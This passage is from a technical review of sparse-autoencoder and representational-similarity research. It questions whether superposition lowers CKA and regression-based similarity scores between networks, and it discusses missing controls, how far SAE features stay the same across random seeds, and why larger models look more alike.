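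A network with a single neuron can show this. Suppose its activation x is standard normal, and a second network's only neuron equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction of the second neuron from the first has a correlation of 0.86 with the true value. An SAE with two latents, one active at a time, can reconstruct x perfectly with one latent for positive values and the other for negative values. The positive latent is identical to the second network's neuron, so predicting from the latents raises the correlation to 1.

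The first neuron may instead store two features in opposite directions, as neurons in the toy models often do. The SAE would find the same two latents in that case, so we can't tell from the rise in the score which description is correct.

Liu and colleagues' training objective makes a rise even more likely. They train the SAEs for two layers jointly, and the loss is the sum of four errors:

MSE(y_a, ŷ_aa) + MSE(y_b, ŷ_bb) + MSE(y_a, ŷ_ab) + MSE(y_b, ŷ_ba),

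where ŷ_ab is the reconstruction of layer a's activations from layer b's latents. The last two terms train each layer's latents to predict the other layer's activations through a linear map, which is exactly what the test then scores. Using new images for the test rules out memorisation. But the comparison is between a linear regression and a network with one hidden layer that has already learned to make the same prediction, and the second should usually win.

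Joint training can't fully explain the improvement, because the SAEs that Longon and colleagues trained separately also improved most predictions of neurons. Both experiments also had the extra nonlinear predictors.

#### Was there a matched control?

As a positive control, Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison with the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the real activations. These reconstructions are necessarily in superposition, because they are sums of twice as many directions as there are neurons. The latents again score higher for most pairs, which shows that the test can detect superposition where it exists. But they describe no control for how often the latents would also score higher where there is no superposition.

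Longon and colleagues come closer by repeating the untrained-SAE control from their toy experiments, but they don't discuss how it performed on the pretrained networks. This control is also easy to outperform, because an untrained SAE keeps only a few random combinations of the neurons for each image and loses much of the neurons' information. A fairer control would keep the original neurons and add as many random nonlinear units as the SAE adds.

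Such controls are important because an SAE can evidently do well on a test without having found the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The two groups' results concern soft matching and regression. Neither group measured CKA, SVCCA or Procrustes similarity on pretrained networks before and after separating the features, so there is no direct evidence from such networks that superposition lowers these scores.

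### Raw scores that are too high

The indirect test assumes that raw scores are too low, but on pretrained networks they can also be too high. *Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to a challenge at ICLR 2026, separates two kinds of agreement that CKA combines, agreement on which category an image belongs to and agreement on how individual images differ. When the images span many categories, the category differences dominate, and CKA mostly measures whether both networks are competent at the task. Restricting the images to dog breeds removes this signal and shows that the networks represent images within the category differently.

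The strong-feature problem can arise in a realistic setting when two classifiers share the directions that separate categories but few other features. Suppose they see images from ten equally common categories. The networks share the nine directions that separate the categories, each with a variance of 10. Each network also has 90 features of its own that vary within categories, each with a variance of 1. The overlap u is 9/99, or 0.09, but CKA is 900/990, or 0.91. On images from a single category, the nine shared directions don't vary, so CKA falls to 0.

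But a low score on dog breeds doesn't prove that two networks store different features. They could store the same features of dogs in different arrangements, and compression would then lower the score as it does in the toy models. Narrowing the set of images removes one cause of misleadingly high scores but doesn't prevent misleadingly low ones. On a broad set of images, both errors can occur at once, and a researcher who doesn't know the features can't tell which is larger.

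The choice of images also makes it hard to generalise from one score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually measure similarity on individual datasets, and that a result on one doesn't necessarily hold on another.

### Different SAEs find different features

Recovered latents could replace planted features as a standard if every SAE found the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

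Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% with nine SAEs on Pythia. Many unmatched latents had clear explanations in words, so a single SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

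These percentages depend heavily on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds fell when they used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which both groups used in the tests on vision networks, were less consistent than ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match across seeds in SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% in SAEs with 4,096 and 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768, although the largest also had more latents active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

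A researcher who counted matching latents could therefore greatly change the apparent overlap between two networks by changing the SAE. Dividing by the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same network would only partly correct for this. Suppose 30% of latents match between two networks, and 42% match when an SAE is retrained on either one. The ratio, 0.71, would equal the true overlap only if the features that SAEs find reliably were no more likely to be shared between networks than the features they find by chance.

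Seed dependence may matter less for regression. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, latents from an SAE on GPT-2 reappeared in about 75% of retrained SAEs on average, and most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Deleting groups of unstable latents did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction or GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. A regression from latents should therefore give similar results whichever seed the SAE used. But average losses are a poor measure of how much rare features matter, and the unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They may matter a lot on the few inputs where they are active.

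It might also be possible to exclude the unreliable latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses statistics from a single training run to predict which features will be stable, and ranks a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. Comparing only the features predicted to be stable would make a count more repeatable, but it would leave out those that are hard for SAEs to learn.

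Seed dependence is another possible explanation for the fall at ResNet50's intermediate layer. Longon and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each copy, so the latents would have matched imperfectly even if the two copies had been identical. Joint training avoids this by using one set of latents for both networks, but it introduces the bias toward predicting the other network.

### Why larger models look more alike

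Kornblith and colleagues found that representational similarity rises with width, and Huh and colleagues found that it rises with capability. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their features less, so superposition lowers their similarity scores less. Gröger and colleagues instead attribute most of the trend in global indices such as CKA to chance similarity and to reporting the best match among many layers.

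The compression reading assumes that the number of features grows more slowly than a model's width, which hasn't been tested. Larger models presumably store more features, and if a model with twice as many neurons also stores twice as many features, compression lowers its score by as much as it lowers the smaller model's. Longon and colleagues, all three of whom also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' paper, speculate nearly the opposite, that the best-performing models may have more superposition. This could explain why better task performance has brought diminishing returns in predicting the brain. The two suggestions could both be true, since size and performance aren't the same thing, but neither paper measures how the number of features per neuron changes with size.

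The evidence for inflation is more direct. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, the ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Two unrelated networks of equal width with uncorrelated neurons would have a CKA of about 0.16 at the bottom of that range and 0.89 at the top. Correlations between real neurons lower these chance scores, but calibrating against shuffled inputs still roughly halved CKA's correlation with capability. In another comparison, of video and language models, calibrated CKA showed no trend with size.

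Nearest-neighbour scores still rise with capability after calibration, so inflation can't explain the rise. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with superposition, arguing that linear projections distort global distances but preserve local neighbourhoods. For random encoders, that is only partly true. Projecting inputs onto 100 neurons typically changes the distance between two inputs by about 7%, whether they are close together or far apart. An input keeps its nearest neighbours if they are much closer than all other inputs, but not if many inputs are almost equally close. Liu and colleagues leave a formal analysis to future work.

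Using more inputs would help separate the two explanations, because it reduces only chance similarity. Any remaining trend could still come from larger models sharing more features, as Huh and colleagues proposed.

Among the vision models in *Dogs aren’t Cars*, by contrast, those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA, which neither compression nor inflation would predict. *Dogs aren’t Cars* proposes that small models lack the capacity to develop representations of their own and rely instead on the category signal that any competent classifier produces. The ten-category example shows how this could raise CKA. If each network has only 30 features of its own instead of 90, CKA rises from 0.91 to 0.97, although the two networks still share the same nine directions.
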